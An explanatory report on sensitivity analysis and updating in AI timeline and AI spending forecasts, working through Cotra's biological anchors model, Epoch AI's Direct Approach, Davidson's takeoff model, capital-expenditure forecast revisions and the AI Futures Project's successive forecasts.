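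US labor productivity has grown by about 2.5% in a year, but this may not be a sign of an AI boom, because output per hour also rises when firms work their existing staff and machines harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes this effect and also accounts for the amount of capital. That measure grew only 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026.

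Acemoglu's forecast, by coincidence, also implies 0.07% a year for AI alone. The measured figure includes every other source of productivity growth, so it can't confirm the forecast. An effect that small would be almost impossible to detect in national statistics. The moderate scenario's 0.8 points a year should become visible if it lasts several years, though not in any single quarter.

A low figure now doesn't rule out a large effect later. Benzell and Fradkin note that firms spent years reorganizing around some earlier technologies before the benefits appeared in output. If AI follows that pattern, productivity statistics from 2026 would look much the same whether the eventual gain was 1% or 20%.

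## Testing a forecast by changing its starting assumptions

Every long-run forecast depends on partly guessed inputs. A forecaster can test how much a guess matters by changing it and running the forecast again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes compute-based forecasts as extremely sensitive, because modest changes in assumptions about the brain's efficiency can move the result by decades.

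Uncertainty analysis measures how widely a forecast's results vary when its assumptions change, and sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs cause that variation. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) notes that economists often call uncertainty analysis "sensitivity analysis". The four tests below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

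### One input at a time

In the simplest test, the forecaster sets one input to a low value and then a high one, keeps the others at their best guesses, and records how the result changes. Repeating this for each input ranks the inputs by how much they affect the result. The test is popular because any change in the result must come from the one input that was changed.

Changing one assumption at a time misses interactions between inputs. In Davidson's eight-year estimate, for example, AI crosses a gap of four orders of magnitude at half an order a year. If the gap is six orders, crossing it takes 12 years, a delay of four. If growth is instead a quarter of an order a year, crossing the original gap takes 16 years, a delay of eight. These delays add up to 12 years, but if both assumptions are wrong, the delay is 16 years because AI also has to cross the extra two orders at the slower rate.

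Changing one input at a time covers a smaller share of the possibilities as the number of inputs grows. The ranges of ten inputs can be represented as the sides of a ten-dimensional cube, with the best guess at the center. All the one-at-a-time tests lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. In three dimensions that ball fills about half the cube, but in ten it fills only 0.25%, so Saltelli and colleagues conclude that the test leaves over 99.75% of the possibilities unexplored. The unexplored part includes all the corners, where several guesses are badly wrong at once. An earlier paper, *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, made the same geometric argument.

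Testing one input at a time is enough if the model is linear, meaning that a given change in an input always has the same effect on the result. A forecast of the amount of compute is linear if the forecaster works in logarithms and no ceiling applies. A forecast of when compute will reach a given level isn't linear, because it divides the remaining growth by the growth rate. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that only 7% had a clearly linear model, yet about a third relied on one-at-a-time tests.

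### Replacing the whole base forecast

A forecaster can also keep the model but use someone else's starting figures and growth rates. This helps when inputs move together. A person who expects an investment boom will usually expect more spending on training, more chip research and more experiments with algorithms, so all three inputs rise at once, as they probably would in reality.

The result is only one alternative, though, and by itself it doesn't show which input caused the difference. The second forecaster may share the first one's mistakes. If the second forecaster never saw the model, they may have estimated slightly different quantities from the ones the model uses.

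### Sampling every input

To test a wider range of assumptions, the forecaster gives each input a probability distribution. A computer draws a value for each input, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The results also form a distribution, and they cover combinations of inputs that the forecaster might not have thought to try.

The distributions are still guesses, and modelers have a reason to make them too narrow. Saltelli and colleagues point out that when modelers are honest about the uncertainty in their inputs, the range of results can be too wide to be useful to whoever asked for it. They cite the economist Edward Leamer, who warned that modelers may then adjust the inputs until the output looks more presentable.

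Forecasters usually draw each input independently for simplicity, which also makes the range of results too narrow if high values tend to occur together. Suppose a ten-year forecast of effective compute has four uncertain inputs, with the typical errors (one standard deviation) in the table below. If the inputs are independent, the forecast is typically off by a factor of about 200. If spending growth and algorithmic progress have a correlation of 0.5, that factor rises to about 500, although no single input has become less certain.

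### Splitting the variance among the inputs

Once the sample exists, the forecaster can divide its variance, a measure of spread, among the inputs. The standard measure, called a first-order Sobol' index, is

share of input X = V(E[Y | X]) / V(Y)

where Y is the result, V is variance and E[Y | X] is the average result for a given value of X. It gives the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X. Further terms of the same kind measure interactions.

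| Input | Typical error | Effect after ten years | Share if independent | Share if correlated | Shapley share if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 2x | 2x | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Spending growth | 1.26x a year | 10x | 19% | 54% | 32% |
| Price-performance growth | 1.12x a year | 3x | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.58x a year | 100x | 75% | 85% | 63% |
| Total | | | 100% | 144% | 100% |

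When the inputs are correlated, their shares add up to more than 100% because learning how fast spending grows also provides information about algorithms, so both shares include some of the same variance. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) warns that Sobol' indices are unreliable when inputs are correlated.

Shapley effects are an alternative borrowed from game theory. The method adds the inputs in every possible order, measures how much variance each one explains when it is added, and averages the results. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) lists two main advantages, which are that the effects are never negative and that they add up to the total variance. Their main drawback is the number of model runs they need. In the example, algorithmic progress still explains the most variance, but spending growth now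 explains a third of it instead of a fifth. A forecaster with limited time should therefore research spending growth more than the independent shares would suggest.

None of the four tests changes the model's structure. The model assumes that more compute makes AI more capable, so changing its growth rates can't show what would happen if that stopped being true.

### Cotra's biological anchors model

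The best-documented case of replacing a base forecast involves the model that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the model has two halves. One estimates how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody knew the amount, so Cotra based her estimate on comparisons with biology, or "anchors".

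| Anchor | What training resembles | Middle estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that learns from feedback within minutes | 10^32 |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network that needs up to days for feedback | 3 × 10^34 |
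| Long horizon | A brain-like network that may need years for feedback | 10^37 |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 |

Cotra put 65% of the weight on the three horizon anchors, 10% each on the genome and evolution anchors, and 5% on the lifetime anchor. She left the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

The other half of the model uses the cost of the largest training run, the price of computation and algorithmic progress to project what developers can afford. It caps spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The probability for a given year is the share of the requirements distribution that a developer could afford by then. That probability reached 46% in 2050 and 50% in 2052, so the median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

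### The same model with superforecasters' inputs

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Some of the questions resembled Cotra's inputs, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Hadshar and the institute, puts the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and leaves everything else unchanged, including the anchors.

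| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters, median | Superforecasters, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $10–70 million |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7–11.2 years |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^17 | 3.6–15 × 10^17 |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6–7.5 years |
| Halving time of compute requirements | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5–3.4 years |

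The superforecasters' starting levels are for the end of 2024. Cotra's figure for FLOP per dollar is from the 2020 model, and Cotra raised it almost tenfold in 2022.

| Result | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters, median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
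| Median date | About 2050 | About 2090 | About 2065 | After 2100 |

Changing the base forecast therefore moved the median by 40 years, while the method and the assumed difficulty of building transformative AI stayed the same. Even the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs gave a lower probability than Cotra's.

Hadshar treats the last two columns as roughly a 90% range. Both columns set every input to an extreme value at once, which would be very unlikely if the inputs were independent. The range is about right if the inputs move closely together.

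Differences in the questions explain some of the 40 years. Tournament participants forecast a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra's price trend included improvements specific to machine learning. The superforecasters' algorithmic forecasts covered one image-recognition task up to 2030, and the rerun extended them to 2100.

Cotra and many superforecasters did disagree about spending, though. Cotra worked backwards from what a company could raise if it thought transformative AI was within reach. Large technology companies had $50–100 billion in cash and market values about ten times higher, so a $100 billion training run in 2040 seemed possible. Many superforecasters instead multiplied the current cost of a training run by a modest factor.

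### How much comes from level and how much from growth

Sources disagree on Cotra's doubling time for spending, so it needs checking first. The spreadsheet behind the comparison uses 2.5 years, while a public version of Cotra's own spreadsheet and Epoch AI's summary both use 2. The public version also weights all the anchors equally, so it doesn't contain all of Cotra's best guesses. Growing from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 requires spending to double every 2.3 years, so 2 and 2.5 could both be rounded from the same estimate. The choice seems to make little difference to the headline result, since Epoch AI reports 47% by 2050 and Hadshar reports 46%.

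Changing the doubling time makes more difference to the size of the disagreement. If the cost of Cotra's largest training run doubles every 2.5 years, it reaches $64 billion in 2040. The superforecasters' largest run costs about $120 million that year, so the gap is 530-fold. The starting level contributes a factor of 29 and growth a factor of 19, which makes the starting level 53% of the gap on a log scale. If Cotra's cost doubles every two years instead, it reaches $181 billion, the gap is 1,500-fold, and the starting level accounts for only 46%.

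Measured in years, the growth rate matters much more than the starting level. If Cotra had changed only the starting level to the superforecasters' figure, the $64 billion run would have come in 2052 instead of 2040. With only their growth rate, it would have come in 2075, and with both, in 2116. The combined delay is 76 years, more than the 47 years from adding the separate delays of 12 and 35, because each doubling needed to make up for the lower start takes 8.4 years at the slower growth rate. This fits Hadshar's finding that the doubling time of spending was the largest single cause of the difference in results.

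The other inputs partly offset each other. The table below compares the two forecasts in 2040, using 2.5 years for Cotra's spending.

| Input | Superforecasters' path relative to Cotra's in 2040 |
|---|---|
| Starting level of spending | 29 times lower |
| Growth of spending | 19 times lower |
| Starting price-performance | 1.8 times higher |
| Growth of price-performance | 5 times lower |
| Algorithmic progress | 4 to 34 times higher |
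| Effective compute | 45 to 420 times lower |

Their optimistic assumptions about algorithms partly offset their pessimistic assumptions about money, though perhaps by less than the table suggests, because Cotra's model limits how far algorithms can improve.

Later data were closer to Cotra's starting level than to the superforecasters', but both forecasts underestimated growth. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, trained in 2022, cost about $50 million to train, already more than the superforecasters' figure for 2024. GPT-4.5's final run cost about $400 million, which is 11 times their figure and two-fifths of Cotra's. The cost of frontier runs has been growing 3.5x a year, while Cotra's doubling time implies 1.3x and the superforecasters' implies 1.1x. A planner who used the two forecasts as high and low cases would have had a range that included the true starting level but fell far short of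 the true growth rate.

### What the superforecasters said when asked directly

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance that transformative AI will be affordable by 2070. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.75% for transformative AI by 2070.

The two figures measure different things. The model estimates when a developer could pay for the training. The survey defined transformative AI as world GDP exceeding its previous record by more than 15% in one year, which would happen only if someone built the AI and the economy responded. The superforecasters gave a higher probability, 13%, to AI that could cheaply replace human labor or change the economy as profoundly, still far below 35%. They probably didn't accept the anchors, or didn't believe that having the compute would be enough to produce such AI.

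The forecasters' direct answers also have problems. In the same survey, their median probability of 15% growth was 3.75% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, even though a later deadline can't make the event less likely. The large gap between their direct and implied answers is a good reason to ask which part of the model they reject, but it doesn't show which answer is better.

### The same exercise on Epoch AI's Direct Approach

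In 2023, Epoch AI published an interactive model called the Direct Approach, which estimates training requirements from scaling laws instead of biology. It samples its inputs from distributions, so its results vary slightly between runs. Hadshar averaged five runs for each set of inputs.

| Result | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
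| By 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| By 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| By 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The experts were the tournament's other participants, and many of them worked on risks other than AI. When asked directly, they gave transformative AI a 16% chance of arriving by 2070, which was also far below what their inputs implied.

Spending growth again made the largest difference. Epoch AI had extrapolated past growth of 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' range was 6% to 11%. The starting level of spending had very little effect.

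The effect of changing an input depends on the value it replaces. The superforecasters expected better algorithms to halve compute requirements every 1.6 years, which is 1.5-fold progress a year. That was faster than Cotra's assumption but slower than Epoch AI's 2.5-fold, so using their estimate brought the forecast date forward in Cotra's model and pushed it back in Epoch AI's.

The two reruns also give a rough idea of how much the choice of model matters. With inputs from largely the same people, the median is about 2090 in Cotra's model and 2065 in the Direct Approach. None of the input tests would have shown this roughly 25-year difference between the models.

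### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

Davidson built on Cotra's model by adding feedback. In the new model, chips and algorithms improve faster and investors spend more as AI takes over research work. With its original settings, the model reached full automation of the economy around 2040.

In 2025, John Crox changed two of the model's inputs. One was the growth rate of effective compute, which started at about 2.5x a year in the original version, while Epoch AI's measurements implied about 12x. This rate can't be set directly, because the model calculates algorithmic progress from research inputs. Each doubling of research inputs gives 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, so Crox had to make research inputs grow 2.4x a year to match the measured threefold annual gain in efficiency (2.4^1.25 is about 3).

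Crox also changed the assumption about how much AI could already do, estimating that the best models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do all of them takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Crox started from the roughly 10^27 effective FLOP used by the 2024 models and estimated that full automation would take 2 × 10^32 instead of 10^36.

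| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Growth only | Late 2034 |
| Present automation only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Separately, the changes save about five and eight years, but together they save 11 rather than 13. One change makes growth faster and the other shortens the distance to cover, and faster growth saves less time over a shorter distance. Multiplying the proportional effects therefore estimates the combined result better than adding the years saved. The simulation starts in 2022, so the original forecast takes 18 years. The growth change alone cuts this to 13 years, or 72% of the original, and the change to present automation alone cuts it to 10, or 56%. Applying both percentages to 18 years gives about seven years, or 2029, close to the model's result.

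The 2.5% guess also matters less when growth is faster. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible, a range that changes the compute needed for full automation by about one and a half orders of magnitude. Growth of 12x a year covers that difference in less than a year and a half, compared with nearly four years at the original 2.5x.

The two changes aren't independent either. To express the models of 2024 in effective compute, Crox multiplied their actual compute by algorithmic progress since 2022, using the same threefold annual rate that went into the growth change. If progress had really been tenfold a year, those models would have had much more effective compute, and the estimate of the compute needed for full automation would rise roughly 20-fold. Correcting the rate only in the growth setting would therefore give a date for full automation that is too early.

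Crox's headline date of 2030 was the mean of several scenarios with different settings. The central scenario gave a date of 2027–28, and the conservative one gave 2035. The aggressive scenario had AI automating all tasks by the end of 2026, which won't happen.

### Why Cotra's forecast was late

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so "late" here means later than most forecasters now expect. In 2022, Cotra moved the median earlier, to 2040. In 2026, Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that the method was sound but one bad input had made the forecast wrong. By his account, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, but they expected algorithms to improve about 1.3x a year and the actual figure was 3x.

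Cotra's estimate came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet's 2012 performance on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, and counted the operations each model needed. The 2019 model needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the number required halved about every 16 months.

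Cotra lengthened this to 2–3.5 years, reasoning that researchers can improve performance on a narrow, well-defined task faster than they can improve general ability. Alexander cites later research suggesting that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and ImageNet was an easy task by then. The adjustment explains only part of the error, because without it Cotra would have assumed 1.7x a year, still far below 3x.

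Cotra had said that she had researched this input least. A defense on Astral Codex Ten, that the ImageNet study was the only one available, is nearly right. Cotra also considered Katja Grace's 2013 review of six fields, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, but most of it predated deep learning.

The share of the lateness that the algorithmic estimate explains depends on how fast Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow. Alexander puts the expected growth at 3.6x a year and the actual growth at 10.7x. On those figures, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a log scale. But Cotra's inputs from 2025 onwards multiply to only 2.1x to 2.6x a year, and Crox gives 2.5x for Davidson. If the expected growth was 2.5x, algorithms account for a little under 60% of the shortfall, and faster-than-expected growth in physical compute accounts for the rest.

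Crox's rerun also supports Alexander's diagnosis less than Alexander suggests. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but the new growth rates alone brought the date forward only to late 2034. Reaching 2030 or earlier also required the new estimate of what AI could already do, which lowers the training requirement, the part of the model that Cotra had based on biology. Algorithmic progress was probably the worst single input, but correcting it alone would have left much of the error.

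Other critics think the method itself was unsound. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that comparisons with brains and evolution can't reliably show how much compute AI needs, and that new methods would make the calculation obsolete anyway. Critics of Alexander's article added that averaging the anchors helps only if each is an imperfect measurement of the right quantity. The evolution anchor, which assumes the average ancestor had roughly a nematode's brain, is hard to defend as a measurement of that kind.

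Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor based on a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days would hardly change the result. This shows that the average doesn't depend much on the outer anchors, but the middle one could still be wrong. The direction of errors also matters. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn changed several inputs in the same direction, assuming faster algorithmic progress and smaller models and giving more weight to the lower anchors. His best guess for the median was 2036, and his aggressive version gave 2032. At Cotra's growth rates, each additional order of magnitude in the training requirement delays the forecast by nearly three years. At the rates measured since, the delay is about one year, so errors in the anchors now matter less.

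Cotra's method has held up better so far than Yudkowsky expected. AI has kept improving fairly predictably with compute, which was the method's central assumption. The main exception is the jump in ability that reasoning models have brought since 2024. Alexander thinks this jump is too small to be the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind, while some critics think it is exactly that. Rerunning the model can't settle this disagreement, because every rerun assumes that compute leads to ability in the way Cotra described.

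Testing the inputs better would have helped in either case. Hobbhahn objected that Cotra's model uses fixed halving times for prices and compute requirements, when it should use distributions that change over time. With fixed rates, uncertainty about growth can't widen the forecast, so her 8% chance by 2030 had to come entirely from the possibility that training requirements are low. Developers could afford the short-horizon anchor's middle estimate around 2040 at her rates, or around 2030 at 10.7x growth a year.

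Changing only the algorithmic rate might not have exposed the problem. Hadshar lengthened the halving time in the superforecasters' inputs from 1.6 to 2.7 years and found that the results hardly changed. But those halving times correspond to progress of 1.5x and 1.3x a year, far below the threefold rate that later research measured.

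## Updating a forecast as new figures arrive

When a new measurement contradicts an input, as the threefold rate of algorithmic progress contradicted Cotra's assumption, the forecaster has to decide how far to move the forecast and explain the change to people who relied on the old figure. Recent examples include forecasts of AI spending and AI progress, which both moved a long way during 2026.

### Splitting a revision into its causes

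Before changing a forecast, the forecaster should compare what it implied for the present with what happened. For a 2040 forecast, only the early years can be checked, and a miss there matters only as far as it bears on the later years. Epoch AI, which scored forecasts of AI progress in 2025, found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone who doubts that benchmarks are a good guide to when such AI will arrive can expect fast progress on them and still expect a late arrival, and has little reason to change that date after a surprising score.

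The next step is to find out how much of the revision comes from new data, how much from a changed model and how much from a changed definition. Only new data are news about the world. A changed model mostly corrects the forecaster's own reasoning, and a changed definition can move the figure when nothing else has happened. To separate them, the forecaster makes one change at a time:

data part = old model with new data − old forecast

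model part = new model with new data − old model with new data

definition part = new forecast − new model with new data, under the old definition

The parts add up to the whole revision, but the size of each part can depend on the order of the changes. If the order matters much, the forecaster can average each part's size over every order, as with Shapley effects.

OpenAI's spending plan shows why definitions need their own line. Part of its apparent rise from $600 billion to $856 billion may come from counting other infrastructure as well as compute. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported a July figure of $750 billion. If this figure covers the same items as the original $600 billion, a bigger plan explains about 63% of the rise on a log scale and a wider definition 37%. (The two July figures could also come from different drafts of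 the plan.)

The forecaster should publish the old and new forecasts for the same milestone, using the same statistic and the same conditions. If the definition has changed, the forecaster should restate the old forecast under the new definition.

### Updating a growth rate by Bayes' rule

Suppose a forecaster believed that compute spending grows 2.5x a year, and new data show 4x. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update if the forecaster can say how uncertain each figure is. The calculation uses natural logarithms, so that being twofold too high counts the same as being twofold too low. It weights each figure by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation:

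log of new rate = (old precision × log of old rate + data precision × log of measured rate) / (old precision + data precision)

| | Growth per year | Natural log | Standard deviation | Precision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old estimate | 2.5x | 0.92 | 0.3 | 11 | 31% |
| New data | 4x | 1.39 | 0.2 | 25 | 69% |
| Updated estimate | 3.5x | 1.24 | 0.17 | 36 | |

A standard deviation of 0.3 means that the old estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.35 a year. The new data are more precise, so the updated estimate lies closer to 4x. The update raises projected spending after ten years about 26-fold and brings 1,000-fold growth forward by almost two years.

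It also helps to check whether the new figure is surprising. The two figures differ by 0.47 on the log scale, which is unremarkable because it is only 1.3 times the typical difference of 0.36, given both uncertainties. If the gap had been three or four times the typical difference, the forecaster should have suspected the data or the old model before averaging the two figures.

Forecasters can easily misuse the formula in two ways. First, they may count the same evidence twice. If two articles report the same company disclosure and the forecaster treats them as independent, the updated rate rises to 3.7x and looks more certain than it is. Second, they may treat one year's growth as a measurement of the long-run rate. If growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.3, a single year is much weaker evidence about the next ten, and the updated rate is only 3.0x, which is usually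 the better figure for a long horizon.

In this formula, new data always reduce the uncertainty, but they can make a forecast of a date more uncertain. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, whether another year of data should narrow its range, the group answered that it should on average, but that the range could widen if AI seemed to be arriving later. Compute and research staff are likely to grow more slowly in later years, which spreads out the possible dates.

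### Nordhaus's test

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test of whether a forecaster makes full use of new information. It takes successive forecasts of one quantity for one fixed date, such as capital expenditure in 2027, and asks whether earlier revisions help to predict later ones. In a good forecast they should not, because someone who expects to raise a figure next quarter already has a reason to raise it now. The usual version fits a line:

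this revision = a + β × previous revision + error

For a good forecast, a and β are both zero. If β is positive, the forecaster reacts too slowly. With a β of 0.5, a 10% rise in the forecast is usually followed by rises of about 5%, 2.5% and so on, so the forecaster should have raised the figure by about 20% at the start. If β is negative, the forecaster overreacts and later reverses part of the change. If a isn't zero, the forecasts drift in one direction regardless of the news.

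Most AI forecasts provide too little data for the test. With eight quarterly revisions, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.35, positive or negative. Adding companies helps less than it seems to, because analysts revise their figures for Amazon and Microsoft in response to much the same news.

### The record of revised spending forecasts

Until the autumn of 2026, most revisions to capital expenditure forecasts were upward. In August, a Barron's analysis of more than a decade of forecasts, republished by Mint, concluded that analysts were raising their estimates for the hyperscalers at historic rates. 鉅亨網's *Bernstein逆勢看多AI！上調伺服器、AI晶片出貨預測、稱2026年是ASIC轉折年* (2026) reports that the consensus forecast for four companies' 2026 spending had risen about 15% since March. Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center IT Semiconductors and Components Market to Surpass $1.8 Trillion* (2026) reports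 that the firm had raised its 2030 forecast significantly since January.

Repeated rises like these suggest a positive β, probably because analysts stay close to company guidance, so each new announcement also raises their forecasts for later years. But investors did not find the rises easy to predict. When Alphabet raised the top of its 2026 guidance from $190 billion to $205 billion in July, its shares fell 7% the next day, which would be odd if everyone had expected the increase.

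Forecasters made several large cuts in November. SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of world spending on AI chips by 28% for 2028 and 40% for 2030. According to EconoTimes, the main causes were slower revenue growth at the leading AI developers and tighter financing, while delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US data centers mattered less. Financing had been central to the firm's optimism in July, when SemiAnalysis's Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) expected AI debt to exceed $7 trillion by 2029. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that Stephanie Link, an investor at Hightower, lowered a projection of data-center spending through 2030 from $7 trillion to $3–4 trillion.

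On December 1, the research firm DIGITIMES cut its forecast of Nvidia's 2027 chip shipments by 500,000 after new US export rules, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. DIGITIMES still expects AI chip shipments from all suppliers to grow 65% in 2027.

| Forecast | Date of revision | Target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of US cloud companies' own data centers (SemiAnalysis) | First half of 2026 | End of 2026 | About 1% |
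| Capital expenditure of four cloud companies (consensus) | March to August 2026 | 2026 | Up about 15% |
| Nvidia chip shipments (DIGITIMES) | December 2026 | 2027 | Down about 5% |
| OpenAI's compute plan (Hess) | February to July 2026 | Total to 2030 | Up 25% |
| Spending on AI chips (SemiAnalysis) | November 2026 | 2028 | Down 28% |
| Spending on AI chips (SemiAnalysis) | November 2026 | 2030 | Down 40% |
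| Data-center spending (Link) | November 2026 | Total to 2030 | Down 43–57% |

How far ahead each forecast looked explains much of the pattern in this table. In mid-2026, SemiAnalysis reported that its forecast of how much capacity the largest North American cloud companies would have built for themselves by the end of the year had moved by only about 1% in six months. Most of that capacity was presumably already under construction, whereas almost everything about 2030 was still undecided. The published figures imply that SemiAnalysis had previously expected chip spending of about $1.05 trillion in 2028 and $1.54 trillion in 2030, which is growth of 21% a year. Its new figures start from a lower level in 2028 and imply growth of 10% a year from then to 2030.

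Part of the cut comes from lower prices. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus* reports that SemiAnalysis reduced its forecast of the total silicon area of AI chips shipped from 2026 to 2030 by 17%. If its forecasts for 2026 and 2027 barely changed, the cut in dollars over the same years is close to 30%, and roughly half of that would come from lower spending per unit of silicon. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum, noticed that the expected price of one future Nvidia chip had fallen from $191,000 to $118,000. Lowering a forecast of the 2030 compute stock by 40% because of this revision would probably be too large a cut.

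Newman also doubted that demand could have changed so suddenly, since SemiAnalysis had identified over 9 gigawatts of capacity for SpaceX's expansion only ten days earlier. Demand probably didn't change that suddenly, but a firm that updates a large model every few months puts all the news since the last update into one revision, so a cut can come well after the events that caused it.

Some readers mistook the revision for a fall in spending. 聯合新聞網's *SemiAnalysis示警 AI基建潮降溫...牽動台鏈* presented the forecast cuts of 28%, 41% and 40% for 2028, 2029 and 2030 as yearly declines. Such declines would leave spending in 2030 at about a quarter of its 2027 level, but SemiAnalysis expects 2030 spending to be more than double the 2026 level.

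The clearest rise is in Wall Street's estimates of capital expenditure for 2026, while the largest cuts are in other people's estimates for 2028 and later. Both sets of estimates can be right if the boom continues for another year or two and then slows. Thoelcke's evidence fits this, since the cloud company CoreWeave was largely sold out through 2027 and the prices of its older chips had risen 30–50% in a quarter. Showing that forecasters were too optimistic and then corrected themselves would require comparing one forecaster's successive figures for the same quantity and date.

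The rises give some reason to think that analysts had been too slow to react. The cuts show that a forecast for 2030 can fall by 40% in one update, which is a good reason to put a wide range around any current figure for that year. But they are no guide to the direction of the next revision, which is about equally likely to be up or down if the forecasts are good.

### The AI Futures Project's successive forecasts

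The AI Futures Project is unusually open about revising its forecasts of when AI will reach several milestones. With an automated coder, the leading company would rather give up its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher makes all of a company's human researchers unnecessary. The project uses "AGI" for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

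When the project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. In December 2025 the project replaced its forecasting model, which moved its median for full coding automation about three to five years later, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). With Lifland's inputs, the old model gave January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how it extrapolated progress, and the new one gave December 2031. The project broke down the larger gap, about five years, by cause.

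| Change | Delay | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Slower measured progress on long coding tasks than expected | 0.6 years | New data |
| Other changes to input estimates | About 0.4 years | Judgment |
| Slower projected growth in compute and research staff | About 1 year | Judgment |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years | Model |
| Progress limited by computing power for experiments | About 1 year | Model |

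Changes to the model account for about three years of the five-year delay and new measurements for little more than half a year, so the delay is mostly not evidence that AI progress had slowed. The two years in the fourth row come from correcting mistakes. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever, although improvements get harder to find. It also overestimated how much AI would help at intermediate levels of ability, and a programming bug caused half of that overestimate.

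*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) changed no forecasts but corrected a mistake in several newspapers. They had compared the project's old mode, the single most likely year, with a new median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the median is later than the mode, so this comparison shows a delay even if the forecast has not changed. Some newspapers had also mistaken a result based on Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, but comparing the 2027 mode with Lifland's new median of January 2035 would make the shift look like seven or eight years.

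In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The evidence came mainly from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

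By a rough calculation, faster measured progress accounts for two-thirds of the 18-month revision and a changed judgment for the other third. The AI Futures Project told a reader that, in its model, a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 moves Kokotajlo's date from June to October 2028. At four months for each half-month step, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by about a year. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Some of the faster progress came from a new version of METR's measure, so the data part also includes a small change of definition.

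The starting dates in the April update differ a little from those published in December, when Kokotajlo's median was 2030 and Lifland's was mid-2032. The revision is somewhat larger when measured from the December dates.

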